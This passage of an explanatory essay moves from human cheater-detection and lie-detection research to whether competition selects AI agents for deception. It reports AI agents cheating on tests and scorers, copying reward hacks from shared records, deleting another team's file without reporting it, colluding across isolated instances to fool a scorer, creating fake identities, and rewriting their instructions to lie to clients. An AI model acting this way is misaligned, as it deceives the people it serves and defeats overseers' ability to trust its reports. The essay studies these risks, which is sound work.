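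Sperber and Girotto then removed the question about cheating from a story in which tourists trade cans of tomato sauce for islanders' bracelets. When asked only whether the trading rule had been respected, none of 30 participants chose the cards that could expose a cheat, and 63% chose the cards for a completed trade. When the question also mentioned cheating, 57% of another 30 chose the cheater cards. In a similar story, a tourist promised to send a photograph later, which made cheating much easier. There, 17% chose the cheater cards when the question didn't mention cheating, and 47% did when it was mentioned. Sperber and Girotto concluded that nobody had yet properly tested whether people have a special ability to detect cheats, and they argue in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that the card puzzle is the wrong tool for testing it.

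The philosopher Jerry Fodor (2000) raised a different objection in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*. He argued that a rule about what people must do differs in logical structure from a description, even if both contain "if" and "then". In the letters task, the participant has to find out whether an if-then statement is true. In the beer task, the participant takes the law as given and only has to find out who is obeying it. The second task may be easier, in which case people should do well on every kind of obligation, whether or not anyone could gain by breaking it.

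Cosmides and colleagues tested this prediction with an invented tribal law requiring people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. When the law applied to people going out at night, which students regard as a treat, 80% chose the right cards. The figure was 52% when the law applied to people staying at home and 44% when it applied to people taking out the garbage. In a second experiment, 72% succeeded with a department store's rule that a manager must approve large sales, but only 32% succeeded with its rule that blue inventory forms go in a metal bin.

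These results refute the claim that people do equally well on every obligation. They partly support Fodor, however, because about half of the participants solved the problems about staying at home and taking out the garbage, well above the usual rate for descriptive rules. But in their reply, Cosmides and Tooby accused Fodor of defending an idea that experiments had repeatedly falsified.

### Accidents and intentions

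The best evidence for a specialised ability to detect cheats comes from an experiment that kept the rule the same and changed only the people who might break it. Cosmides and colleagues told about 350 participants that a good school, paid for by high local taxes, admitted only children who lived in its town. Volunteers were sorting the applications, and participants had to choose which documents to check for violations. The instructions did not ask them to look for cheats.

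The stories differed in whether the volunteers had children to place, whether they meant to break the rule, and whether they could easily do so. When all three were true, 64% of participants chose the right cards. The figure fell to 46% when any two were true, and to 26% when one or none was. Participants were much worse at finding honest mistakes than fraud, even though the school still stood to lose money on children who were not entitled to a place.

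A theory about how people interpret the rule does not predict this, because the rule never changed. Sperber and Girotto could reply that overhearing a plot makes violations seem more relevant. But Cosmides and colleagues point out that violations should have seemed most relevant when parents were plotting to get around safeguards, since success would show that the safeguards did not work. Participants did worse in that case than when there were no safeguards. Their argument is good, though the evidence about intentions comes from variations on a single story about school places.

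Some evidence also suggests that detecting cheaters takes little effort. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* found that having to hold something else in memory made people worse at an ordinary version of the problem but had little effect on how well they solved social contract problems. Brain injury may also impair this ability more than similar kinds of reasoning. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues described a patient who did much worse on social contracts than on rules about safety precautions, though healthy people find the two about equally easy. This is weak evidence because it comes from one patient.

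People's success with precautions also complicates the claim. When Cosmides and colleagues described taking out the garbage as dangerous and the red rock as protection, 72% of participants solved the problem, up from 44%. They proposed that people have a second specialised system, this one for hazards. That may be right, but a more general tendency to look for possible harms would also explain part of the improvement.

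If people had evolved specifically to detect cheats, we might expect them to remember cheats' faces especially well. Some studies have found that they do, but *Trustworthy Tricksters* cites others in which people remembered whoever had surprised them. In those studies, people remembered the cheats when most players cooperated and the trustworthy players when most cheated.

There is fairly convincing evidence that people are quick to check for intentional cheating when a rule rations something desirable, but not that they have a separate mental mechanism for doing so, let alone one that evolved by natural selection. The question remains open, and a 2025 review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, lists the cheater detection system as one of several candidate explanations for moral judgment.

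The information on the cards is always accurate. If a man's card shows no tattoo, he has none, and participants only have to decide which records to check. Trivers's subtle cheats would hide the record or lie about it.

### Judging lies by how people look and sound

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies of lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Almost 25,000 people had watched, heard or read statements, usually by strangers, and judged whether each was true. They had no special equipment or training and could not check the facts. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since about half of the statements were lies.

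People recognised 61% of true statements as true but only 47% of lies as lies. In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that individuals barely differed in their ability to detect lies, but differed much more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were telling the truth.

One reason for the low accuracy is that liars give few clues. DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying in 2003 and found that most had little or no connection with lying. For example, liars do not reliably avoid eye contact, although people all over the world believe they do.

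In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Bruno Verschuere and colleagues told people to judge statements only by how detailed they were. Across nine studies, these people told lies from truths with 59% to 79% accuracy, while people who used whatever signs they liked performed at about chance. This suggests that statements contain useful information that people normally don't use. The rule might stop working if everybody used it, though, because liars who knew about it could add details.

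Most of these experiments involve strangers telling lies that matter little. Friends, rivals and relatives can compare a statement with years of past behaviour and ask awkward questions. The 54% figure is therefore good evidence of how well people detect lies from demeanour, but not of how often lies go undetected in ordinary life.

### How people catch lies outside the laboratory

In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked about 200 students how they had discovered a lie someone had told them. Most said they had relied on other people's accounts, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. These results show that laboratory experiments had excluded nearly all the information people use to catch lies. The students could not report lies they had never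 discovered, so the study does not measure what share of lies people catch.

In 2010 J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw gave judges some background information about the situation in which people were speaking, and their accuracy at detecting lies rose to about 75%. This fits the card experiments well, since people can do much better when they have something to check a statement against.

Another possible reconciliation is that most statements are true. In a survey of 1,000 American adults published in 2010 by Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster, 60% said they had told no lies in the previous 24 hours, and about 5% had told half of all the reported lies. These figures are self-reported, so lying may be more common than they suggest, but diary studies have also found that most people lie only once or twice a day.

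When lies are rare, judging people by their demeanour is less accurate than believing everyone. If someone hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, and judges them with the accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo found, they will catch 47 lies but wrongly doubt 351 truths. About 12% of their accusations will be correct. Their overall accuracy will be 60%, whereas believing everyone would give 90%. Levine argues that people therefore believe others by default until something triggers suspicion. This default is sensible in most conversations, but it leaves people vulnerable to the few who lie often.

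People trust by default, but they don't believe everything they are told. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Fabrice Clément and colleagues argued that communication could not have lasted in human evolution unless listeners had ways to avoid being misled too often. On their account, people judge a source by its competence and goodwill, and a claim by how well it fits what they already believe, neither of which requires reading the speaker's face.

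Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's coauthors, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He notes that most propaganda and advertising persuades far fewer people than its makers hope, and that people tend to reject claims that conflict with their beliefs unless they get good reasons or trust the speaker. A 2025 meta-analysis of news judgments by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, supports this. On average, people rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, and were more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. But researchers often choose false stories that fact-checkers have already exposed. These may be unusually implausible, and a plausible lie from a trusted friend is much harder to detect.

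Plausibility checks also fail when the listener knows nothing relevant, and gossip can be false. A subtle cheat can exploit both weaknesses by cheating only on favours that nobody else sees. These defences explain how people can detect many lies despite reading faces badly, but skilled liars still have an advantage.

### Self-deception as a countermove

Trivers thought that one way to lie well was to believe the lie, an argument he and William von Hippel set out in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Hiding the truth takes mental effort and can make a person nervous, but someone who believes a falsehood has nothing to hide. If others discover the falsehood, they are also likely to punish an honest mistake less than a lie, much as participants in the school experiment were less attentive to honest mistakes than to fraud.

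Von Hippel and Trivers used "self-deception" broadly, to cover both people who unconsciously know the truth and people who stop looking for information as soon as they like what they have found. Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested the second kind in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017). They paid participants to write a persuasive description of a man after watching videos of his behaviour. Participants could stop watching whenever they chose, and those who saw early evidence for the side they were paid to support tended to stop sooner. Their own opinions shifted towards that side, and those who had become biased wrote more persuasive descriptions.

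Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele provided stronger evidence in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), because they controlled more of the steps. Participants took an intelligence test and were then rewarded for accurately estimating how well they had done. Some already knew they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These participants were more confident, even though overconfidence could lose them money. The researchers also gave everyone imperfect feedback, which made some more confident than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. The people who became more confident then got better evaluations in face-to-face interviews.

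People may seek out opportunities for bias. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied advisers who could earn a commission by recommending a particular product. Learning about the commission before judging the products makes it easier to believe that the profitable one is better. In experiments with more than 9,000 participants, over 40% preferred conditions that made such bias easier, and about 30% preferred conditions that made it harder. The second group's preference counts against the view that natural selection made self-deception universal, though self-deception could still be a general tendency with many exceptions.

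These experiments show that people become biased when they have something to gain by persuading others, and that the bias can help them. They do not show that the participants still knew the truth at some level, so many philosophers would call this wishful thinking rather than self-deception. The experiments also cannot show that the bias evolved to help people deceive others, because overconfidence might have other benefits, such as encouraging people to attempt difficult things.

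The 54% figure raises a more serious objection. If people can hardly tell a liar from an honest person by demeanour, a liar has little reason to hide the signs of lying, let alone to do so by acquiring false beliefs that could lead to bad decisions. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies when the stakes are high and they know each other. That is true, but much of the improvement outside the laboratory comes from checking facts, and a witness or a receipt can expose a false claim even if the speaker believes it. Self-deception should therefore help most with claims that are hard to check, such as how talented or well-meaning someone is. The experiments on confidence tested this kind of claim.

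### Is there an arms race?

People's poor accuracy at detecting lies from demeanour could mean that there has been no evolutionary arms race between lying and detection, or that there has been a long one in which liars kept up, as the Red Queen hypothesis would predict. Researchers can't tell which, because there is no record of how well earlier humans lied and detected lies.

Mercier compares the evolution of human vigilance to the evolution of an omnivore's diet, and rejects the comparison to an arms race. An animal that eats only one kind of food needs few defences against poison. An omnivore can eat many more things, but only because it has learned to be careful about them. Mercier suggests that people similarly became more open to what others told them as they got better at evaluating it. One piece of evidence is that tired or distracted people tend to fall back on what they already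 believed. They mostly do not become gullible about everything, as they should if clever defences were their only protection against clever liars.

Comparing listeners to omnivores is a useful correction because it explains why listeners became better at evaluating claims without assuming that liars drove every step. There could still be an arms race over particular kinds of claim. Fraudsters change stories that have stopped working, but food plants do not usually become more poisonous because an omnivore has learned to recognise them.

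The human evidence supports the first half of Trivers's argument better than the second. People care a great deal about cheating and readily look for it when someone has a motive, but there is little sign that this has made them good at detecting lies. There is only indirect evidence that they deceive themselves to escape detection. The clearest escalation is cultural. People have responded to fraud with witnesses, written contracts, audits and police, and fraudsters have responded with forged documents and false references. These defences don't require larger brains and can spread within a few years, much as detection improves with experience in McNally and Jackson's model.

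## Whether AI agents are under comparable selection

Selection among AI agents would have to work without genes, as the spread of audits and forgeries does. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must leave more copies than others.

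Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the Price equation, which shows how these conditions combine. If *z* is a trait, such as how often an agent cheats, and *f* is the number of copies an agent leaves, then from one generation to the next

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*, *z*) / (average *f*) + average difference between copies and originals

The first term is selection, and it is negative if agents that cheat less leave more copies. The second term covers changes that occur during copying.

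Suppose half of all agents cheat in 10% of tasks and the other half in 30%, so the average is 20%. If 60% of new versions come from the more honest half, selection lowers the average to 18%. But if each new version also cheats 3 percentage points more often than the version it came from, perhaps because developers made it more persistent, the average rises to 21%.

DNA mutations are mostly small and random, so in animals the second term rarely changes a trait much in one generation. Developers can redesign an agent completely between versions, so for AI agents the second term could outweigh selection, in either direction.

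### What gets copied, and who chooses

| What gets copied | How a trait passes on | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact copies, and later versions built from earlier ones | Developers, who decide what to release, and buyers |
| Fine-tuned versions (models given extra training for a particular job) | Companies adapt a version that already works | The companies that adapt them and their customers |
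| Prompts and stored strategies | People reuse instructions, and agents read notes that they or other agents saved | Users, automatic checks and other agents |
| Design habits | Developers reuse data and training methods, and rivals imitate them | Developers, guided by sales and evaluators' scores |

Inheritance does not require exact copying. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. The new model therefore resembles its predecessors to some extent.

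The selection pressures in the four rows can conflict. For example, a prompt that makes an agent exaggerate might spread among sales teams while the developer of the underlying model is training the model not to.

Stored strategies come closest to spreading without any human choice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A rejected cheat can therefore still spread widely if other agents can read it, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing leaves no offspring. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses "mis-evolution" for a related danger, in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory.

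### How much models differ

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of runs, and that four models anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

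The estimates are imprecise enough that the order of the best models could easily be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it clearly meets the condition of variation.

Not all of this cheating is deception. Gray Swan counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The failure to report the deletion could be concealment or carelessness.

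The scores also suggest that versions from the same developer can differ widely. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. One would expect differences this large between related models if redesign matters more than inheritance, but the scores do not show whether the developers were trying to reduce cheating.

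They also don't show that honest models win more customers. Published scores might help honest models do so, since Faisal describes the tracker as the first independent yardstick for a question every buyer should ask. But buyers have other qualities to compare too. Google's newest models cheated more than the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they read.

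### The case that competition favours deceit

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development. He expects competing companies and armed forces to adopt whichever agents work best, and to give them more freedom because human oversight is slow and expensive.

Hendrycks gives the example of two agents, one that must never break the law and one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice. It may seldom do so, but it will have an advantage whenever it does, and buyers who see only the results will prefer it. Hendrycks similarly argues that agents spread if they are useful or merely appear useful.

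On this argument, a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete theirs. Hendrycks also suggests that several generations of AI might pass within minutes once AIs design their successors, whereas a human generation takes decades. He accepts that strong international coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

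The example of the two agents is persuasive as long as lawbreaking stays hidden. An agent with more options does better only if using them brings no penalty, and customers may refuse to deal with an agent they know is willing to break the law.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. An agent that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. If selfishness means little more than spreading successfully, it is unsurprising that selection favours it. An agent that spread because customers trusted it would be selfish in much the same sense. Hendrycks therefore needs a further argument to show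 that agents spread by deceiving people, and the best part of that argument is the advantage of hidden lawbreaking.

### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that selection does not always favour selfishness. Boudry (2025) summarises their article in *The Selfish Machine*, where he accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but compares their evolution to that of dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, yet most are friendly because breeders do not let dangerous dogs reproduce. Some breeds are aggressive because their breeders wanted them to be.

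On this view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Farm animals are domesticated because people decide which of them breed. Cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes human control altogether becomes feral. Boudry considers today's AI systems clearly domesticated, since people decide which to develop and release, and mostly want them to be friendly and cooperative.

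Boudry does not think competition between companies changes this, because a ruthless company can still sell a safe product if its customers want one. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, and an airline known to be dangerous loses passengers. Governments competing for military power also have little use for a weapon that deceives its owners.

The comparison with breeding is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfishness. It works less well for deception, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people can act only on "external and visible characters". A dog that bites and an airliner that crashes are easy to identify, but a successful lie looks like the truth. Breeders who removed every dog that growled would get quieter dogs, some of which might still bite. Buyers who drop every agent they catch lying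 could end up with honest agents or with agents that are harder to catch.

Complaints about AI agents give some idea of what users notice. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 2.4% as faking a measurement and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports. The low figures for faking and tampering may mean that hidden misconduct is rarer, or that users notice a deleted file much sooner than a rigged test.

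The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry thinks it would be dangerous to let superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian environment, and took such scenarios more seriously after reading Hendrycks. Friederich became less worried about evolution producing selfish AIs, but remained worried about other risks. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, an editor of the journal issue that carried their article endorsed its criticism of the evolutionary argument. The remaining dispute is largely about whether people will keep control over which systems get copied, and whether they will be able to see what they are choosing.

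### When agents design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist, cites both sides and builds a model in which AIs design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Mutations in DNA are roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor quite unlike itself and never return to the old design. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree. The population starts at the root and moves one step outwards in each generation.

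If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

Here *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*. This probability depends only on how *m* works. Fitness, *f*ₘ, is the computing power that people give to the descendants of *m*.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, the population gets steadily worse, because people have nothing better to choose. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, so a mediocre program can beat an excellent one by designing better successors.

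Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only further copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that reachable programs can attain or come arbitrarily close to.

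The reason is that locked copies preserve every success. Suppose η is 10% and the best programs have a fitness of 2. Programs that keep experimenting lose a tenth of their offspring to locking in each generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.8, while locked copies of the best program double. After 50 generations, the ratio of locked copies to experimenting programs has grown nearly 200-fold.

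To study deception, Harris gives each program a capability *c* and a deception strategy *d*, and assumes that their contributions to fitness simply add up:

*f* = *f*_C(*c*) + *f*_D(*d*)

With locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions then approach their maximum. Suppose genuine capability earns every agent 1 unit of computing power, and fooling the evaluators earns 0.1 more. If deceivers start as 1% of the population and both types copy themselves faithfully, deceivers outnumber honest agents after 49 generations. With a smaller bonus, deceivers would still become the majority, but it would take more generations.

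This answers part of Boudry's objection, because people choose the winners in every generation and still end up selecting for deceit. But the result is about how much deception contributes to fitness, not how often agents lie. The most successful strategy might be to lie once in a thousand tasks, when the reward is large and nobody is likely to check.

### What the model leaves out

Harris assumes that capability and deception are independent, so a capable agent can add the best deceptive strategy without giving anything up, but they may not be. Suppose an agent spends a share *s* of its effort on deceiving evaluators and the rest on the task. If its fitness is 10(1 − *s*) + 4*s*, any deception lowers its fitness. If deception has diminishing returns, so that fitness is 10(1 − *s*) + 4√*s*, the fittest agent spends 4% of its effort on deception, and selection would favour a small amount of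 deception instead of the maximum.

Deception might also increase with capability. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat. But by Gray Swan's scores, some of the newest models cheated least, so a model's inclination to cheat may change separately from its ability to do so.

The model also leaves out communication, as Harris acknowledges. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the agents as collaborating.

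In Harris's tree, a trait passes only from a program to its descendants, and branches never merge. If agents learn from one another, a deceptive strategy can spread through unrelated programs within a single generation, so removing one family of programs would not remove the strategy. Warnings about deceivers could spread in the same way, so communication does not necessarily help deceit. Vaid's result is worrying because agents copied a cheat even when they could see that a reviewer had rejected it.

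The most important omission from Harris's model is probably that nobody learns to detect deceit, so a deceptive strategy earns the same bonus however common it becomes. McNally and Jackson obtained stable mixtures of deceivers and cooperators only because deception worked less well as it spread. Adding this effect would change Harris's result. If the bonus were 0.1 minus half the deceivers' share of the population, it would reach zero when deceivers made up 20%. With faithful copying and no sudden swings, deceivers would increase only until they reached that share.

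Evaluators learn, so a constant bonus seems unrealistic over many generations. But agents may change faster than evaluators, so the model could still be fairly accurate for the period before evaluators catch up.

Locking is more plausible for AI than for animals, because developers can store a model and run exact copies of it years later. But they also retire old models, and a model that did well on last year's tests may do badly on this year's. If the tests keep changing, the population has no fixed maximum to approach.

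### Whether objective tests would remove the problem

Harris suggests giving computing power to AIs according to their performance on well-defined tasks, with no human judgment involved. An agent could then gain nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. Harris says this would not end reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in a test to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted.

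Existing tests suggest that this is a serious limitation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the honest pass rate was 26.1%. A developer who selected models by pass rate would prefer one that honestly solved 26% of the tasks and passed another 15% by cheating to one that honestly solved 35%.

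Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

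A program that scores a test has no beliefs, so fooling it is not the same as deceiving a person. The difference is smaller in practice, because people read the scores and draw false conclusions from them. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If that happens often, objective tests could still select indirectly for agents that deceive people.

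Objective criteria work best where a wrong answer cannot pass, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. They are much harder to devise for legal advice, negotiation or management, because people often cannot define a good result in advance. Objective criteria therefore seem to be a useful but partial remedy. They remove the direct reward for flattering a judge, but their value depends on how well the test measures what people want.

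### How the conditions differ from those of primates

Models of animal deception depend on a few quantities, such as how much deceivers lose by hiding their actions and how often others detect them. The table compares these quantities for primates and AI agents. The last column is a judgment about direction only, since nobody has measured most of them for either group.

| Condition | Monkeys and apes | AI agents | Likely effect |
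|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of deceiving | Time, energy and the risk of attack | A simple lie takes about as much computing as the truth | Favours deceit |
| Chance of detection | Depends on what companions see and remember | Testers can repeat a test many times, but users often cannot check the work | Could go either way |
| Repeated dealings | Years among the same companions | Each copy may run briefly, but customers use the same model repeatedly | Favours honesty |
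| Identity and reputation | An animal cannot change its face | Model names are public, but an agent can open a new account | Could go either way |
| Readable internals and records | Companions see only behaviour | Developers can record actions and examine the network | Favours honesty |
| Speed of copying | Years per generation | Almost immediate | Could go either way |
| Cost of extra intelligence | Brain tissue uses scarce energy | Buyers pay for it because it is useful in other work | Favours deceit |

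A baboon that stares at an imaginary predator has to stop what it is doing, and its victims may attack if they see through the trick. An AI agent can write a false sentence with hardly any extra effort, although a long deception takes more because the agent has to keep its story consistent and may have to alter records. The main deterrent must therefore be what people do to agents they catch. If a lie gains 1 unit when it succeeds and evaluators catch 1% of lies, the penalty has to exceed 99 units for lying to lose on average.

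Penalties that large are possible for AI models because many copies share one reputation. A baboon's companions can punish only the cheat and perhaps its relatives, but when one copy of a model deceives an important customer, the customer may stop using every copy. Selection acts on the model, so the penalty matters even if the copy responsible was going to run for only ten minutes. Repeated dealings therefore favour honesty more strongly than the short life of each copy suggests, provided that customers discover the lie and know which model was responsible.

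Testers also have an advantage that no primate has, because they can put identical copies of a model in the same situation repeatedly without giving any copy information about the other runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, 500 independent runs have a 98% chance of including at least one cheat. If it cheats in only 0.1% of runs, 500 runs will probably include no cheating. These estimates also assume that testers recognise cheating and that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work.

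Identity is less reliable when agents deal with strangers. Siberian jays can ignore warnings from neighbours they do not trust, but an agent that cheats under one name might return under another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cases in which the model created fake identities to deceive software developers, in simulations run with some safeguards switched off. Reputation will work better where someone verifies who runs each agent.

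Records and readable internals could bring AI agents closer to Heller and Mohlin's model, in which individuals see one another's true preferences whenever deception fails. Developers may have some of that access, but agents and customers dealing with another company's model usually do not. Reading a network's internals is also imperfect, and Heller and Mohlin found no stable state for games like the prisoner's dilemma when reading is imperfect. If developers discard every agent whose records show an intention to deceive, they may be left with both honest agents and agents whose records hide the intention.

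AI agents can be copied quickly, which helps whichever improves first, deception or the defence against it. A developer who finds a deceptive habit in an agent can correct it and replace every copy within days, whereas a cautious baboon cannot pass its caution to the whole species. But a new deceptive trick can spread just as fast. In McNally and Jackson's model, vigilance never lags behind deception. If it does lag among AI agents, deceivers could become much more common than they would be in the stable mixture before the defence catches up, and some customers might by then have stopped trusting agents altogether.

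A larger brain is a burden to an animal, but companies pay for more intelligent AI agents because those agents write better software or do better research. An agent therefore gets most of what it needs for skilled deception as a by-product, which removes one of the main limits on deceit. Detectors can use the same intelligence, but only if people pay for monitoring as readily as they pay for the work itself.

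Generality might also affect agents' dispositions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* models players that face many different games and lose fitness for every rule that applies to only one of them. If that loss is large enough, selection favours players with a general concern for others' payoffs over players with a separate rule for each game. The concern can be altruistic or spiteful, depending on whether one player's actions tend to help or harm the other. A general-purpose agent faces far more kinds of situation than a baboon does, so a broad disposition may be more efficient for it than many special tricks. However, the model assumes that players can see one another's preferences, which a deceiver would try to prevent.

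## Deception and detection in experiments with AI agents

Researchers can let artificial agents compete, keep the successful ones and measure how their honesty changes. The experiment closest to natural selection, from 2009, used simulated robots with very simple neural networks. More recent experiments use language models, which can lie far more skilfully, but most lack some of the conditions that selection requires.

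### Robots competing for food

Selection does not always make robots secretive. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments in which robots evolved to cooperate and even behave altruistically within a few hundred generations. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes another experiment, in which small colonies of robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. Robots that could signal to one another visually did significantly better.

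In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. At most eight robots could feed at once, so each had an incentive to hide the food's location from the others.

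Thirty-three genes determined how a robot's neural network responded to what the robot sensed. In each generation, the researchers bred from the best-scoring 20% of 1,000 robots, with mutation and sexual recombination. They assigned the offspring to groups at random, so the groups were not families. They evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations each.

At first the robots switched their lights on at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of the blue light came from there. The robots then evolved to follow the light. Lighting up near the food then attracted competitors, so selection began to suppress it. The information in the light peaked in generation 16 and then fell steeply for about 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

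However, some robots kept lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never did so, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. On average, robots were still slightly attracted to blue light, probably because so many gathered at the food that even occasional flashes revealed its position.

Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining light to weakening selection. Suppose that lighting up at the food lowers a robot's score by 10% when the others strongly follow blue light. Once most robots have stopped lighting up there, blue light is a poor guide to food and the others mostly ignore it, so lighting up might lower the score by only 1%. Selection is then too weak to remove the behavior as fast as mutation reintroduces it.

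The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not strong. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through the experiment, robots lit up near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light carried as much information as before, because the robots had become better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

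The robot experiment differs from earlier models, where honest animals and bluffers form stable mixtures because each type does better when it is rare. Rare signallers in the experiment had no such advantage, but they lost too little for selection to eliminate them. The robots also mostly concealed information, which is a mild form of deception compared with what a language model can do.

### Bidding agents that rewrite their own instructions

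A language-model agent can change its behaviour by rewriting its own instructions, without genes or further training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents change when they compete for contracts. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client and two bidders. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

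GPT-4o acted as the client and chose between the bidders based on what they said, without seeing their true prices and abilities. Another instance of GPT-4o, the auditor, did see them and counted the false claims. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choices 96% of the time and largely agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive.

The researchers tested six models from 2025. After a session, one of the two bidders learned the result, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its instructions once. Some agents had permission to misrepresent themselves if that helped them win. The others were told to highlight their strengths, and their instructions did not mention lying. The table shows how often each agent won and how many of its sessions contained at least one falsehood, before and after the revision.

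| Model | Wins, lying not mentioned | Sessions with a falsehood | Wins, lying permitted | Sessions with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% |
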